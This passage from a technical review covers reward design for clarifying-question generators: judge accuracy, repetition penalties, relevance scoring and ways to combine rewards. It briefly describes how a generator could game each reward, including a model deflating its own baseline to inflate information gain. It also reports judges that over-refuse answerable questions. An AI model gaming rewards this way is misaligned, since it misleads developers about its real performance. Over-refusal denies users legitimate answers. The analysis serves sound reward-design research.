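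Wrong labels are certainly part of the explanation. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) examined 100 apparent errors by its own detector and attributed 26 to incorrect labels, but only three of the 25 errors on unanswerable SQuAD questions (12%) were due to wrong labels. Stronger models make fewer real mistakes, so bad labels should account for a larger share of their apparent errors, but going from 12% to over 90% would be a big jump. Some leniency also seems likely, because a model that sees a plausible answer next to a passage may find support for it too easily.

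Judges also make mistakes in recognizing whether a reply is a refusal. The three judges in *AbstentionBench* (2025) were 88–89% accurate and missed 17–25% of refusals. CLARITI avoids much of this difficulty by giving the judge fixed phrases such as "I don't know".

Checking for redundancy is harder because the judge has to recognize partial answers. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered questions and passages so that models should refuse to answer, and asked the models to name the reason. The models handled missing information best. They did worst when the text covered the right subject at the wrong level of detail, which they often misreported as missing information. The question about the exact Python version is an example, because the report gives "Python 3" but not the full version number. Those models are now old and current ones have probably improved, but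 developers should still test partial answers separately, because a judge could do well on clear cases and fail on these.

### Making the judge more reliable

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt, but that may only replace false answers with needless refusals. When Sinha and McDonald added an example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already had two answerable ones, 12 of the 13 models declined more answerable questions. Overall, the models gave a net 55 fewer false answers but withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions, about three-quarters of which had been reasonably close to correct. Muhamed and colleagues found an extreme case in GPT-4o, which missed only 4.3% of the cases it should have refused but also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. A judge like that would reject most good questions in CLARITI's answerability check.

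Combining models worked better in the radiology test. Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question, which cut false answers by four percentage points without a detectable loss in overall accuracy. The gain is modest, biases shared by the models would remain, and the method would multiply judge calls during training.

A small classifier can learn to use the judge's hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text, to predict whether a passage answers a question. This takes less compute because the judge doesn't have to write anything. Lavi and colleagues found that such a classifier detected unanswerable questions better than prompting the same model did, but its detection rate fell by about 30% on datasets it had not seen in training. For a simpler method, which measures position along a single direction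 in the hidden states, the rate fell by only about 7%.

The choice of training examples matters too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained classifiers of this kind on two small models. For some, the unanswerable examples kept their original passages, such as one about the Eastern Bloc paired with a question about the Western Bloc. For others, the researchers left the passage blank. On SQuAD, the classifiers that had seen real passages reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 and 0.87, against 0.86 and 0.82 for the others. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions.)

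Even an unanswerable question about a bug report usually concerns the same bug, so a judge that only checks whether the subject matches would approve nearly everything. To find out whether a judge does this, developers need people to label questions about real bug reports, but they may not need many labels. *The RAT* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini approved too much when judging retrieved text, and that even a large number of its judgments could not replace a modest number of human ones.

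## How can repeated and generic questions be detected?

A check for repetition has to compare a question with other questions, and the choice of comparison determines which faults it can find.

| Fault | Bug example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Two questions in a set seek the same fact | "Can you share the stack trace?" and "Please paste the full traceback" | Questions within one set |
| The generator reuses a template for every input | "Which version are you using?" on every bug report | Sets about different inputs |
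| Rollouts for one input converge | All eight rollouts for the CSV bug ask only for the stack trace | Sets about the same input |

If a generator asks every user for the version, the operating system and the steps to reproduce the bug, the questions within each set are all different, so only a comparison across inputs would reveal the template. Rollouts that converge on the same questions don't harm a user, who sees only one set, but they do harm training because identical rewards give GRPO no learning signal. They also matter to anyone who wants many different questions about one text, such as a teacher writing a quiz.

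*RAGEN-2* (2026) measures template reuse in the reasoning of AI agents by testing whether a piece of reasoning can be matched to the input that produced it, out of 64 candidates. If the model reuses templates, every input fits equally well and accuracy drops toward chance, which is 1.56%. The same test could be applied to clarifying questions. Q4 ("Can you provide more details?") would fail it, but Q2, the useful request for a stack trace, would do hardly any better because it also fits most bug reports.

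### Word overlap

Much of the evidence on repetition penalties comes from self-play between a problem-writer and a solver. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, rewarded the problem-writer most when the solver's most common answer made up half of its attempts. A writer could satisfy that reward with endless versions of one suitably difficult problem, so they subtracted a penalty for repetition. Two problems belong to the same cluster if their distance, defined as 1 minus their BLEU score, is below 0.5. The penalty for problem x is its cluster's share of the batch:

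$$r_{\text{rep}}(x) = \frac{|C(x)|}{B}$$

Here |C(x)| is the number of problems in the cluster and B is the number in the batch. If 32 problems in a batch of 128 form one cluster, each loses 0.25 from a reward of at most 1. The penalty seems to have helped, since the solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks was 49.07 with it and 45.76 without it.

Huang and colleagues chose BLEU because it is fast, but it measures wording. The two requests for a stack trace in the table, for example, share only the word "the". In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 of R-Zero's later problems by the underlying mathematical task. The three most common types made up 59.5% of the sample, and clustering by BLEU had split the largest type across 22 clusters. Rewording a problem can therefore avoid nearly the whole penalty. If a type made up 22% of a batch,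 each of its problems would lose 0.22 in a single cluster, but only 0.01 if they were spread evenly across 22 clusters.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that R-Zero's question diversity score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, which also suggests that the penalty is too weak. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* and *Learning What to Practice*, both from September 2026, still use BLEU to detect repeats.

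### Embedding similarity

For claim checking, Roy Dipta and colleagues compare embeddings instead. Their diversity reward for a set of n questions is

$$R_{\text{div}} = -\frac{s_2 + s_3 + \dots + s_n}{n}$$

Here sᵢ is the highest cosine similarity between question i and any question before it. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between q₁ and q₂, 0.3 between q₁ and q₃, and 0.4 between q₂ and q₃. Then s₂ is 0.9, and s₃ is 0.4, the higher of the third question's two similarities. The reward is −(0.9 + 0.4)/3, or about −0.43.

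Because the formula uses the highest similarity, one near-copy lowers the score however different the other questions are. Order matters slightly, because the same three questions asked in the order q₁, q₃, q₂ would score −(0.3 + 0.9)/3 = −0.40. Longer sets also tend to score worse. If every question after the first has a highest similarity of 0.5, a set of two scores −0.25 and a set of five scores −0.40. Roy Dipta and colleagues offset this with a separate reward for asking roughly as many questions as a reference decomposition contains. The formula compares questions only within a set, so it cannot detect a template that the generator uses for every claim.

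Embedding scores can also be hard to turn into a yes/no decision. In *Enhancing Question Generation through Diversity-Seeking Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Policy Decomposition*, Ren, Wang and Rafferty (2025) trained generators with three methods and tested them on three sets of passages. Average word overlap between questions with the same passage and intended answer ranged from 49 to 72 out of 100, but an embedding-based similarity stayed between 92.7 and 95.4. Questions that share an answer should be fairly similar, but a threshold separating the varied generators from the repetitive ones would still have to fall within that 2.7-point range.

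One remedy, used in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), is to translate each mathematics problem into a short Python program with neutral variable names and embed that program instead of the question's wording. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits then looks similar to one about cars and wheels if the same calculation solves both. Leaving out this translation lowered the solver's average from 52.59 to 50.79.

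Clarifying questions have no such program, but their answers can be compared instead. Two questions are probably duplicates if the same passage in the complete report answers both. CLARITI's judge already writes these answers during the answerability check, so comparing them would take little extra computation, although it would not help with unanswerable questions.

### CLARITI's judge and its short memory

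Vijayvargiya and colleagues rejected embeddings because they expected errors in both directions on such technical text. They give no error rates, but the concern is reasonable, since a single word such as "export" or "import" can change which fact a question seeks. They use a judge instead. Its input is the current question set and the "last 2 cached generations", which are sets the generator wrote earlier. The judge counts the current questions that resemble either an earlier question or another one in the same set:

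$$r_{\text{diversity}} = 1 - \frac{\text{similar questions}}{\text{total questions}}$$

A set that scores below 0.5 earns nothing from the later checks. In a set of three, one similar question gives 0.67, which passes, and two give 0.33, which fails. If two of the three questions duplicate each other, the set fails if the judge counts both as similar but passes if it counts only the extra one. The prompt's wording suggests counting both, but a judge could easily count only one.

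The prompt also doesn't define "similar", and it omits the bug reports, so the judge can't determine whether a question about the Python version is generic or appropriate to the particular bug. A single count covers repeats both within the set and across sets, so a low score doesn't show which kind occurred.

The effect of remembering only two sets can be estimated from R-Quest, the system that Li, Huang and colleagues built to improve on R-Zero. It also uses a judge, but compares each new problem with K others drawn at random from the batch and rejects it after a single match. If a share p of the other problems are of the same type, the chance of passing is about

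$$(1-p)^K$$

R-Quest makes eight comparisons per problem, so a batch of 500 problems takes 4,000 judgments instead of the 124,750 needed to compare every pair. A problem whose type makes up 10% of the batch passes 43% of the time, and one whose type makes up 30% passes 6% of the time. By the fifth round, the five largest types made up 24.0% of R-Quest's training problems, compared with 69.0% of R-Zero's.

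CLARITI's memory resembles K = 2 because it has two cached question sets. A template that appears in 30% of question sets would be missing from both about 49% of the time, and one that appears in 10% would be missing from both 81% of the time. The penalty should still discourage common templates over many updates, but any single score depends heavily on chance.

A check that covers only recent questions also misses repeats of older ones. R-Zero compares problems only within the current batch, and the share that repeated problems from earlier rounds rose from 71% to 84%, as judged by GPT-4o. R-Diverse stores embeddings of the usable problems from all earlier rounds and penalizes both the highest and the average similarity to them. Its share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. Removing both penalties lowered the solver's average score by 2.71 points.

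Old repeats matter less for clarifying questions than for practice problems. A solver gains little from practicing the same problem again, but a user with a new bug doesn't care what the generator asked someone else last month. CLARITI needs to measure how common a question currently is, and a larger random sample of recent sets would show that more reliably than the last two sets.

### The same question can earn different rewards

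CLARITI compares each set of questions with earlier sets, so a set's diversity score depends on what the generator wrote before. For example, a set containing Q2 and one question specific to the CSV export scores 1 if neither cached set included a request for a stack trace, but 0.5 if one of them did, even though the questions and the bug are the same. The penalty for a template also disappears once the generator stops using it, so the generator can start using it again.

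It also matters which sets are in the cache. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe them in the main text as coming from the same training batch, but their appendix refers to different batches. If the cache changed after every rollout, the check would compare each of the eight rollouts for one report with different sets. From the third rollout on, both cached sets could be about the same bug. The check would then penalize rollouts for asking similar questions, even if they had all found the best question. Scoring all eight against the same sets from other reports would avoid this.

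### Keeping rollouts varied through the training objective

Ren and colleagues prevent convergence without comparing questions at all. Most reinforcement learning pushes a generator toward whichever output earns the most. They instead train theirs to produce each question with a probability proportional to its reward. If three possible questions earn 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the generator should write them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. Their generator writes a short summary before the question, but without that step the quantity that training minimizes is

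$$\left[\log \pi(q) - \log\frac{r(q)}{Z}\right]^2$$

Here π(q) is the probability that the generator writes question q, and r(q) is the question's reward. A second network estimates Z, the total reward of all possible questions. The loss is zero when the two probabilities match.

Variety is measured by the BLEU overlap among five questions generated for each passage and answer, so lower numbers mean more variety. REINFORCE, in the last column, is an older algorithm that raises the probability of rewarded outputs.

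| Test set | Before reward training | Proportional objective | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, first split | 49.9 | 55.3 | 56.9 | 67.8 |
| SQuAD, second split | 52.9 | 58.6 | 61.9 | 71.7 |
| NewsQA | 39.7 | 49.2 | 55.4 | 63.6 |

All three methods made the questions more alike than they were before reward training. The proportional objective preserved the most variety, though only slightly more than PPO on the first split, and it did not clearly reduce quality. Its questions matched the human-written ones slightly better than the other two methods' questions did on all three test sets. GPT-3.5 rated fewer of its questions answerable than REINFORCE's on the first split (86.4% against 90.1%), but slightly more on the other two splits.

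This objective does nothing about templates. A generator could learn the same varied mixture of generic questions for every bug report.

### When the best question is a common one

Diversity and quality can conflict, but a more diverse system can also score lower on a quality measure without writing worse questions. *R2DQG* (2025), a system that writes questions from databases of facts, scored 36.9 on a diversity measure, compared with 20.1 for the strongest quality-focused system. Its word overlap with human-written questions was lower, at 58.2 against 65.5, but word overlap penalizes new phrasing by design, so these figures don't show that its questions were worse.

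R-Quest provides better evidence because its developers measured what the solver learned. Increasing the number of comparisons from eight to sixteen reduced repetition further, but the solver scored lower in mathematics in every round tested. Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that the stricter check rejected harder versions of familiar problems. Removing the novelty check lowered the best average only from 51.64 to 51.02, so checking for repetition had only a modest benefit.

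The conflict is greater for clarifying questions because the best question, such as a request for the stack trace, may be the same for many inputs. Suppose 60% of incomplete reports lack a stack trace and a good generator asks for it whenever it is missing. At least one of CLARITI's two cached sets would then contain the same request 84% of the time, so the check would usually count a useful question as a repeat.

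The generator could respond by asking for "the stack trace from the failed CSV export". Vijayvargiya and colleagues want questions to name concrete details like this, and the detail may help the user a little, but the question still requests the same information. If the judge accepts it as different, the reward mainly teaches the generator to insert nouns from the report.

Repeats within a set are simpler to handle, because a second request for the same stack trace yields no new information. Developers could therefore penalize these repeats in the reward and only monitor similarity across inputs. CLARITI's answerability check would still reject Q4, but it would allow a routine request for version numbers. The full reward doesn't eliminate such requests either. One of the trained model's three questions about a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, just asked for the relevant software versions.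 Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not test a model trained without the diversity check, so it is unclear how much comparing questions across reports contributes.

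## How can the relevance of a question be turned into a number?

A judge can check redundancy, answerability and repetition by comparing a question with existing texts. Relevance is harder to check because it depends on what would change once someone had the answer. For example, a stack trace is relevant to the CSV bug only if having it makes the coding agent repair the export more often.

Asking a judge to rate relevance directly avoids that problem but works badly. When Roy Dipta and colleagues tried it, nearly every question scored about 0.9. Almost any question a model writes about a claim concerns the same people and events as the claim, so a judge that mainly checks for a matching subject will give good and bad questions similar scores.

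Other methods base the relevance score on the effect of a question's answer. Developers can estimate in advance how much each kind of information helps, remove an answer and check whether the result changes, or measure how much an answer improves a model's prediction.

### Weights for kinds of information

CLARITI uses estimates made in advance. Vijayvargiya and colleagues started with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs with tests that check whether a repair works. Experts had already rated how incomplete its bug reports were and written down what was missing. Two of the researchers used the experts' notes on 112 of the vaguest reports to derive six categories of missing information, including error information (what is failing) and expected behavior (what should happen instead).

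GPT-5 then marked which categories each of 500 reports contained and rewrote every report three times, each time leaving out a random selection of those categories. These rewrites included the 700 incomplete reports on which the coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Each of the 700 lacked one to three categories, so the researchers needed a way to divide the drop among the missing categories.

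They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Add the contributors one at a time, record how much the result changes when each one joins, and average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

Here n is the number of contributors, S is the set that joined before contributor i in a given order, and v is the result a set achieves. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs with neither error information nor implementation details, 35% with error information alone, 25% with implementation details alone and 50% with both. Error information adds 15 points if it comes first and 25 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. Implementation details add 5 or 15 points, for a value of 10. The two values add up to the full 30-point gain.

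Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained three statistical models to predict the agent's success from six yes/no inputs, one for each category, rather than testing every combination of categories. They then applied SHAP, a technique that computes Shapley values for a model's predictions, and averaged the absolute value of each category's contribution.

| Category | Mean SHAP value | Weight in the main text | Weight in the appendix |
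|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.183 | 0.340 | 1.0 |
| Implementation details | 0.098 | 0.184 | 0.6 |
| Version and environment | about 0.088 | 0.163 | 0.59 |
| Reproduction steps | about 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.42 |
| Expected behavior | 0.057 | 0.105 | 0.58 |
| External references | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.23 |

(The paper's text gives four of the SHAP values. The two approximate ones follow from the main-text weights, which are the SHAP values divided by their sum.)

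To score a set of N questions, a judge assigns each one to a category, or marks it irrelevant, and the reward is the average weight:

$$r_{\text{relevance}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\text{category}_i)$$

With the appendix weights, Q1 (the exit code) and Q2 (the stack trace) both score 1.0 as requests for error information. Q3, about the cache manager, scores 0.6 if the judge classifies it as a question about implementation details, and the generic Q4 presumably scores 0. The average for the set is 0.65. Q1 scores as high as Q2 because the category doesn't depend on whether the report already contains the answer, so CLARITI needs its other checks to catch questions the report already answers. Averaging also discourages some useful questions. Q2 alone scores 1.0, but adding a sensible question about the Python version lowers the score to about 0.80.

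### How far to trust the weights

Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals for the categories overlap, and they call the ranking an indicative trend, but the reward is computed as if the ranking were settled.

The researchers report that their statistical models were more than 80% accurate, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But if the agent succeeded on only 23.7% of the rewrites, always predicting failure would be right 76.3% of the time, and 80% accuracy would be a modest improvement.

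An average SHAP value also depends on how often a category is missing. In a simple additive model, a category that raises success by 30 points gets an average value of 15 points if half the reports include it, but only 5.4 points if 90% do. External references may rank last partly because few reports included any.

The paper's text and its table of categories also disagree on two figures. In the text, expected behavior is the most common gap, missing from 65% of the vaguest reports, and error information is missing from 33%. In the table, these figures are swapped. Vijayvargiya and colleagues justify the weights by arguing that the most common gaps are not the most important ones. If the table is right, error information is both the most common gap and the most valuable, and their argument is much weaker.

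The second contradiction is between the two lists of weights. The appendix list looks like the SHAP values rescaled so that the largest is 1, but rescaling would give expected behavior a weight of about 0.31, not the listed 0.58. Expected behavior also ranks above reproduction steps in the appendix but below them in the main text.

The evaluation probably used weights close to those in the appendix, and the training may have too. Multiplying each model's share of questions in each category by the appendix weights and adding the results gives 0.560 for GPT-5 nano, 0.572 for GPT-5 and 0.625 for CLARITI, close to the reported 0.576, 0.580 and 0.622. The main-text weights give only 0.16, 0.16 and 0.19. Under the appendix weights, a question about the error scores 1.7 times as much as one about expected behavior. Under the main-text weights, it would score 3.2 times as much, but even a perfect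 set of questions would score only 0.34 for relevance, while the other three checks can each give 1.

### Taking an answer away

Category weights give every stack-trace question the same credit, whatever the bug. A removal test instead measures the effect of one particular answer. Roy Dipta and colleagues' check for redundant sub-questions is part of such a test. A judge sees the claim and the answers, but not the source document, and predicts the verdict once with all the answers and once with one removed. If the prediction from all the answers is correct, the set earns a coverage reward of 1, and otherwise 0. The two predictions together determine each question's necessity score.

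| Verdict with all answers | Verdict without this answer | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Necessary | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | Redundant | +½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neutral | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | Harmful | −1 |

This works better than a rating because each prediction can be compared with a known verdict, and the judge doesn't have to decide what "relevant" means.

One of their examples is the true claim that the goalkeeper Marko Dmitrović plays in La Liga, Spain's top football league. The model asked who plays for the club SD Eibar and which league Eibar plays in. The answers were that Dmitrović plays for Eibar and that Eibar plays in La Liga. Given both answers, the judge should conclude that the claim is supported. If either answer is removed, nothing links Dmitrović to La Liga, and the judge should reply "not enough information". That reply counts as wrong, so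 each question scores +1.

Suppose the model also asks when Dmitrović was born. Removing the answer doesn't change the verdict, so that question scores ½. If the third answer were instead the false statement that he plays in Serbia, the judge would probably reject the claim. Only removing that answer would restore the correct verdict, so its question would score −1 and the other two would score 0.

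The reward for the whole set is the lowest of its scores:

$$R_{\text{nec}} = \min_i R_{\text{nec}}^{(i)}$$

Roy Dipta and colleagues chose the minimum because an average could mask one harmful question among several necessary ones. But no set can contain both kinds under their definitions, because a question can be necessary only if the verdict from all the answers is correct, and harmful only if that verdict is wrong. The minimum does penalize a single fault more than an average would. The false answer about Serbia lowers the set's reward to −1, compared with about −0.33 under an average. The harmless question about his birth lowers it from 1 to 0.5, compared with 0.83 under an average.

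The test also undervalues answers that can replace each other. If two answers each refute a claim alone, removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged, so both questions count as redundant even though the set needs one of them. Shapley values would divide the credit between them, because each answer is added before the other in some orders. However, they require more predictions. For three questions, Shapley values need a prediction for each of the eight subsets of answers, while the removal test needs only four predictions.

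Despite these weaknesses, the necessity score seems to be useful. Removing it from training lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 4.8 points, more than removing any of the four other rewards tested.

### Measuring how much a reply helps

A removal test has only two outcomes, changed or unchanged, so it misses an answer that makes the right result more likely without settling it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measured the change in probability instead. Their system, CIGAsk, trains a model to decide whether to answer a question immediately or ask the user for clarification. The reward for a clarifying question is based on its information gain:

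$$IG = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid \text{without reply})$$

Here y* is the known correct answer, and P_ref is the probability that a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed during training, assigns to it. Both terms include the clarifying question and differ only in whether the user's reply follows it.

For example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the correct answer is 73,260. If the frozen model gives that answer a probability of 0.45 before the reply and 0.90 after the user specifies 2019, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. In the paper's example, a model that was only prompted to clarify asked for "more context", and the user just repeated the request. Such a reply would leave the probability near 0.45 and the gain near zero. An unanswerable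 question would also gain little, and so would a redundant one, since the model already has the information it requests. Information gain therefore covers three of CLARITI's four properties with one measurement.

CIGAsk limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2, so that one surprising reply can't dominate training. It has a separate reward for deciding when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

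Li and colleagues tested the parts on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. F1 here measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the words in the final answer match those in the correct answer.

| Training | F1 overall | F1 after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
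| No reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Gain measured by the model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise. In the last row, measuring the gain with the model being trained was worse than not rewarding information gain at all. Li and colleagues attribute this to a reward that shifts whenever the model changes. A more direct problem may also be that a model that measures its own gain can raise it by becoming worse at answering without the reply.

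The measurement also depends on which model plays the user. In the main experiment, this was GPT-4o, which was given the user's intended meaning. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the user instead, overall F1 fell to 0.677. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the small model's reply matched the user's intention only once, so good questions often got misleading replies.

### Looking beyond the next reply

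Some questions recover little information themselves but lead to better questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, designed their reward to account for this. They took 4,930 real requests to a commercial assistant and had language models list the goals and details in each, about six on average. They then created vague versions of the requests with some of these goals and details removed. A question's value can therefore include the number of removed items that it recovers.

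Before training, a language model that could see the hidden facts proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user replied. The result was a map of possible conversations. The reward for a question has two parts:

$$R = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(F_1^{(k)} - \lambda L_k\right)}_{\text{lookahead}} + \underbrace{\alpha\,\min(\text{facts recovered},\,\delta_{\max})}_{\text{immediate gain}}$$

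For the lookahead part, the procedure samples K possible continuations of the conversation. F1 measures how well the final answer covers the facts in the full request without adding unsupported assumptions. L is the number of turns, and λ is a small penalty for each one. The immediate part adds α for each fact recovered, up to a limit.

One of their vague requests is "Palo Alto Japanese food". The user wants a restaurant for a business dinner, near University Avenue, at about $120 a head, with a private room. Suppose α is 0.1 and λ is 0.05. A question about area and budget recovers two facts, for an immediate gain of 0.2. If conversations from there reach an average F1 of 0.7 after two more turns, the lookahead is 0.7 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 and the total is 0.8. A question about the occasion recovers only one fact, for a gain of 0.1. But learning that it's a business dinner suggests asking about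 a private room, so the average F1 might reach 0.9 after two more turns. The lookahead would then be 0.8 and the total 0.9, so the question about the occasion would score higher even though it recovers fewer facts at first.

Training a 27-billion-parameter model this way raised F1 on the vaguest requests from 0.38 to 0.67. Removing the lookahead part lowered the result to 0.60, and removing the immediate part lowered it to 0.66. On requests that lacked only a clear goal, the full method reached 0.64, and removing either part reduced this to 0.58 or 0.60. Much of the improvement did not depend on comparing rewards, since imitating the best conversations in the map alone gave 0.63 on the vaguest requests and 0.60 on the others.

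Zhang and colleagues weight every hidden fact equally, so a preference for a private room counts as much as the budget. CLARITI's weights were meant to avoid this. It seems possible to combine the two approaches by weighting each recovered fact by how much its category matters, but neither group tried this.

### Would another answer change the program?

All the methods so far need either a correct answer or a complete request. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the relevance of programming questions without either. If two reasonable answers to a question would lead to programs that behave the same, the user doesn't need to choose between them.

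CONTRA does not train a generator. It filters questions that a model has already proposed. A language model first removes those that don't concern the program's behavior or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes two plausible answers, three programs based on each answer, and at least seven inputs on which to run all six. A group's output on an input counts as stable if at least two of its three programs agree. The question passes if

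$$o_A(x) \neq o_B(x) \quad \text{for at least one input } x$$

where o_A and o_B are the stable outputs of the two groups.

Suppose a user requests a program that finds the most common word in a text. A model might ask how to handle ties, with "return the first to appear" and "return the first alphabetically" as possible answers. For the input "red blue red blue", the first group of programs should return "red" and the second "blue", so the question passes. If a bug makes one program in the first group return "blue", the group's majority output is still "red" because of the other two. A question about whether to use a loop or a library function should fail, because both versions would return the same word.

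Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 incomplete and 80 complete programming tasks for which people had listed the questions worth asking. Averaged over four models, its F1 was 41.2%, compared with 27.3% for the best alternative. F1 combines precision, the share of a method's questions that were on the list, with the share of listed questions it found. With GPT-5-mini, removing the program comparison lowered F1 from 35.4% to 32.6%. Precision fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of listed questions found rose from 34.6% to 38.9%, so the comparison also rejects some questions worth asking. One likely reason is that seven inputs may miss the case where two programs differ.

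Better questions improved the final programs only slightly. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of programs passed the tests, compared with 62.5% when the model decided for itself whether to ask.

CONTRA currently gives a yes or no. A developer could turn it into a graded reward by using the share of inputs on which the groups differ, but that would favor common differences over serious ones. For example, a choice that affects only empty files might matter more to the user than one that changes the format of every output line.

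### Cost, labels and gaming

| Method | Information needed | Main computation | Likely way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category weights | Agent results from incomplete reports, collected once | One judge call per question set | Present any question as a request for error information |
| Removal test | Correct verdict for each claim | One judge call per question, plus one per set | Ask fewer questions, so that each is decisive |
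| Information gain | Correct answer to each request | A simulated reply and two probability calculations per question | Get the simulated user to reveal the answer |
| Facts recovered, with lookahead | List of hidden facts for each request | Many simulated conversations before training | Pack several requests into one question |
| Program comparison | None | Six programs and their test runs per question | Ask about trivial choices that alter the output |

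Category weights take the least computation during training but are probably the easiest to game, because a question's reward depends only on its label. The trained CLARITI model generated questions about error information more than twice as often as GPT-5 did, as intended, but some of those questions are borderline. For the bug in Sphinx, one question requested screenshots of both the correct and the incorrect output. The judge labeled it as error information, although half of it concerns expected behavior. Under the appendix weights, that label is worth 1.0 instead of 0.58. The question is still good, but a generator could learn to raise the reward of bad questions by adding "and what error do you see?"

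Methods that measure a question's effect are harder to satisfy with wording alone, and their designers guarded against some of the remaining tricks. Roy Dipta and colleagues also reward the model for asking a suitable number of questions. Li and colleagues forbid the simulated user to give any numbers, so it can't reveal the figure the model is supposed to find. Zhang and colleagues cap the immediate reward for questions that recover many facts at once. They also fix the candidate questions before training, so the model can't earn rewards by inventing questions that exploit a new trick.

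When a claim has no known verdict, Roy Dipta and colleagues count a question as necessary if removing its answer changes the judge's verdict in either direction. The drawback is that a false answer can also count as necessary, as the one about Dmitrović playing in Serbia would. Even so, a model trained with correct verdicts for only 10% of the claims averaged 84.6% accuracy on familiar datasets, compared with 86.3% for one trained with all of them.

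Computation can also be reduced. Roy Dipta and colleagues replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with eight small classifiers, which cut training from 240 GPU-hours to 48 and lowered accuracy by half a point. The 48 GPU-hours exclude the 24 hours needed to train the classifiers. A faster version of CONTRA tests only the questions it is about to ask, which avoids 66–96% of the checks. With this version, F1 barely changed for three models but fell from 50.5% to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

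The methods that measure an effect are all hard to apply to bug reports. Information gain needs a specific correct answer, but programmers can often fix a bug in several ways, and a reply could lead to a good repair without making the reference repair more probable. A removal test would require running the coding agent again for each missing answer. CONTRA's approach would require six attempted repairs per question in a large codebase.

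Developers could still use a removal test to check category weights before training. They could run the agent twice on each of 200 bug reports, once with the answer to one question and once without it, then compare the benefit across categories. That would take 400 agent runs, compared with 8,000 to reward every CLARITI rollout by its outcome in one pass through the training reports. With 200 questions spread over six categories, the results would be rough, but they should show whether requests for error information help much more than the rest.

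## How can the separate scores be combined, and what does each rule reward?

GRPO needs a single reward for each rollout, so a developer with four scores has to merge them. The merging rule determines what happens to a question set that does well on some properties and badly on others. Take three invented sets, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Set | Non-redundancy | Diversity | Answerability | Relevance |
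|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Set A is strong except that few of its questions have answers. Set B is mediocre on every check. Set C is perfect except that the user can't answer any of its questions. As before, subtracting the redundant share from the answerability score gives the share of questions that are both new and answerable. That share is 20% for A, 40% for B and zero for C, so a sensible rule should probably rank B first and C last.

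### Sums, products, minimums and gates

The most common rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score sᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

With equal weights, A and C both earn 0.75 and B, the best set, comes last with 0.70. Non-redundancy and answerability alone would rank the sets correctly, with sums of 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 1.0 for C. Diversity and relevance add 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0, which moves B to last place and ties C with A. Neither of these two scores depends on whether a question has an answer, so C earns full credit on both for varied, relevant questions that nobody can answer. This is compensation, in which success on some criteria makes up for failure on another.

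A developer could put B first by giving answerability more than a third of the total weight and splitting the rest equally among the other three scores. But raising one weight lowers the others. With 0.4 on answerability and 0.2 on each of the rest, a set that scores zero on relevance and is otherwise perfect earns 0.80, up from 0.75 under equal weights.

Rubrics usually work the same way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard version, in which a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. A developer can also group several criteria into one item that counts only if all of them are met.

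A product makes compensation harder:

$$R_{\text{product}} = \prod_i s_i$$

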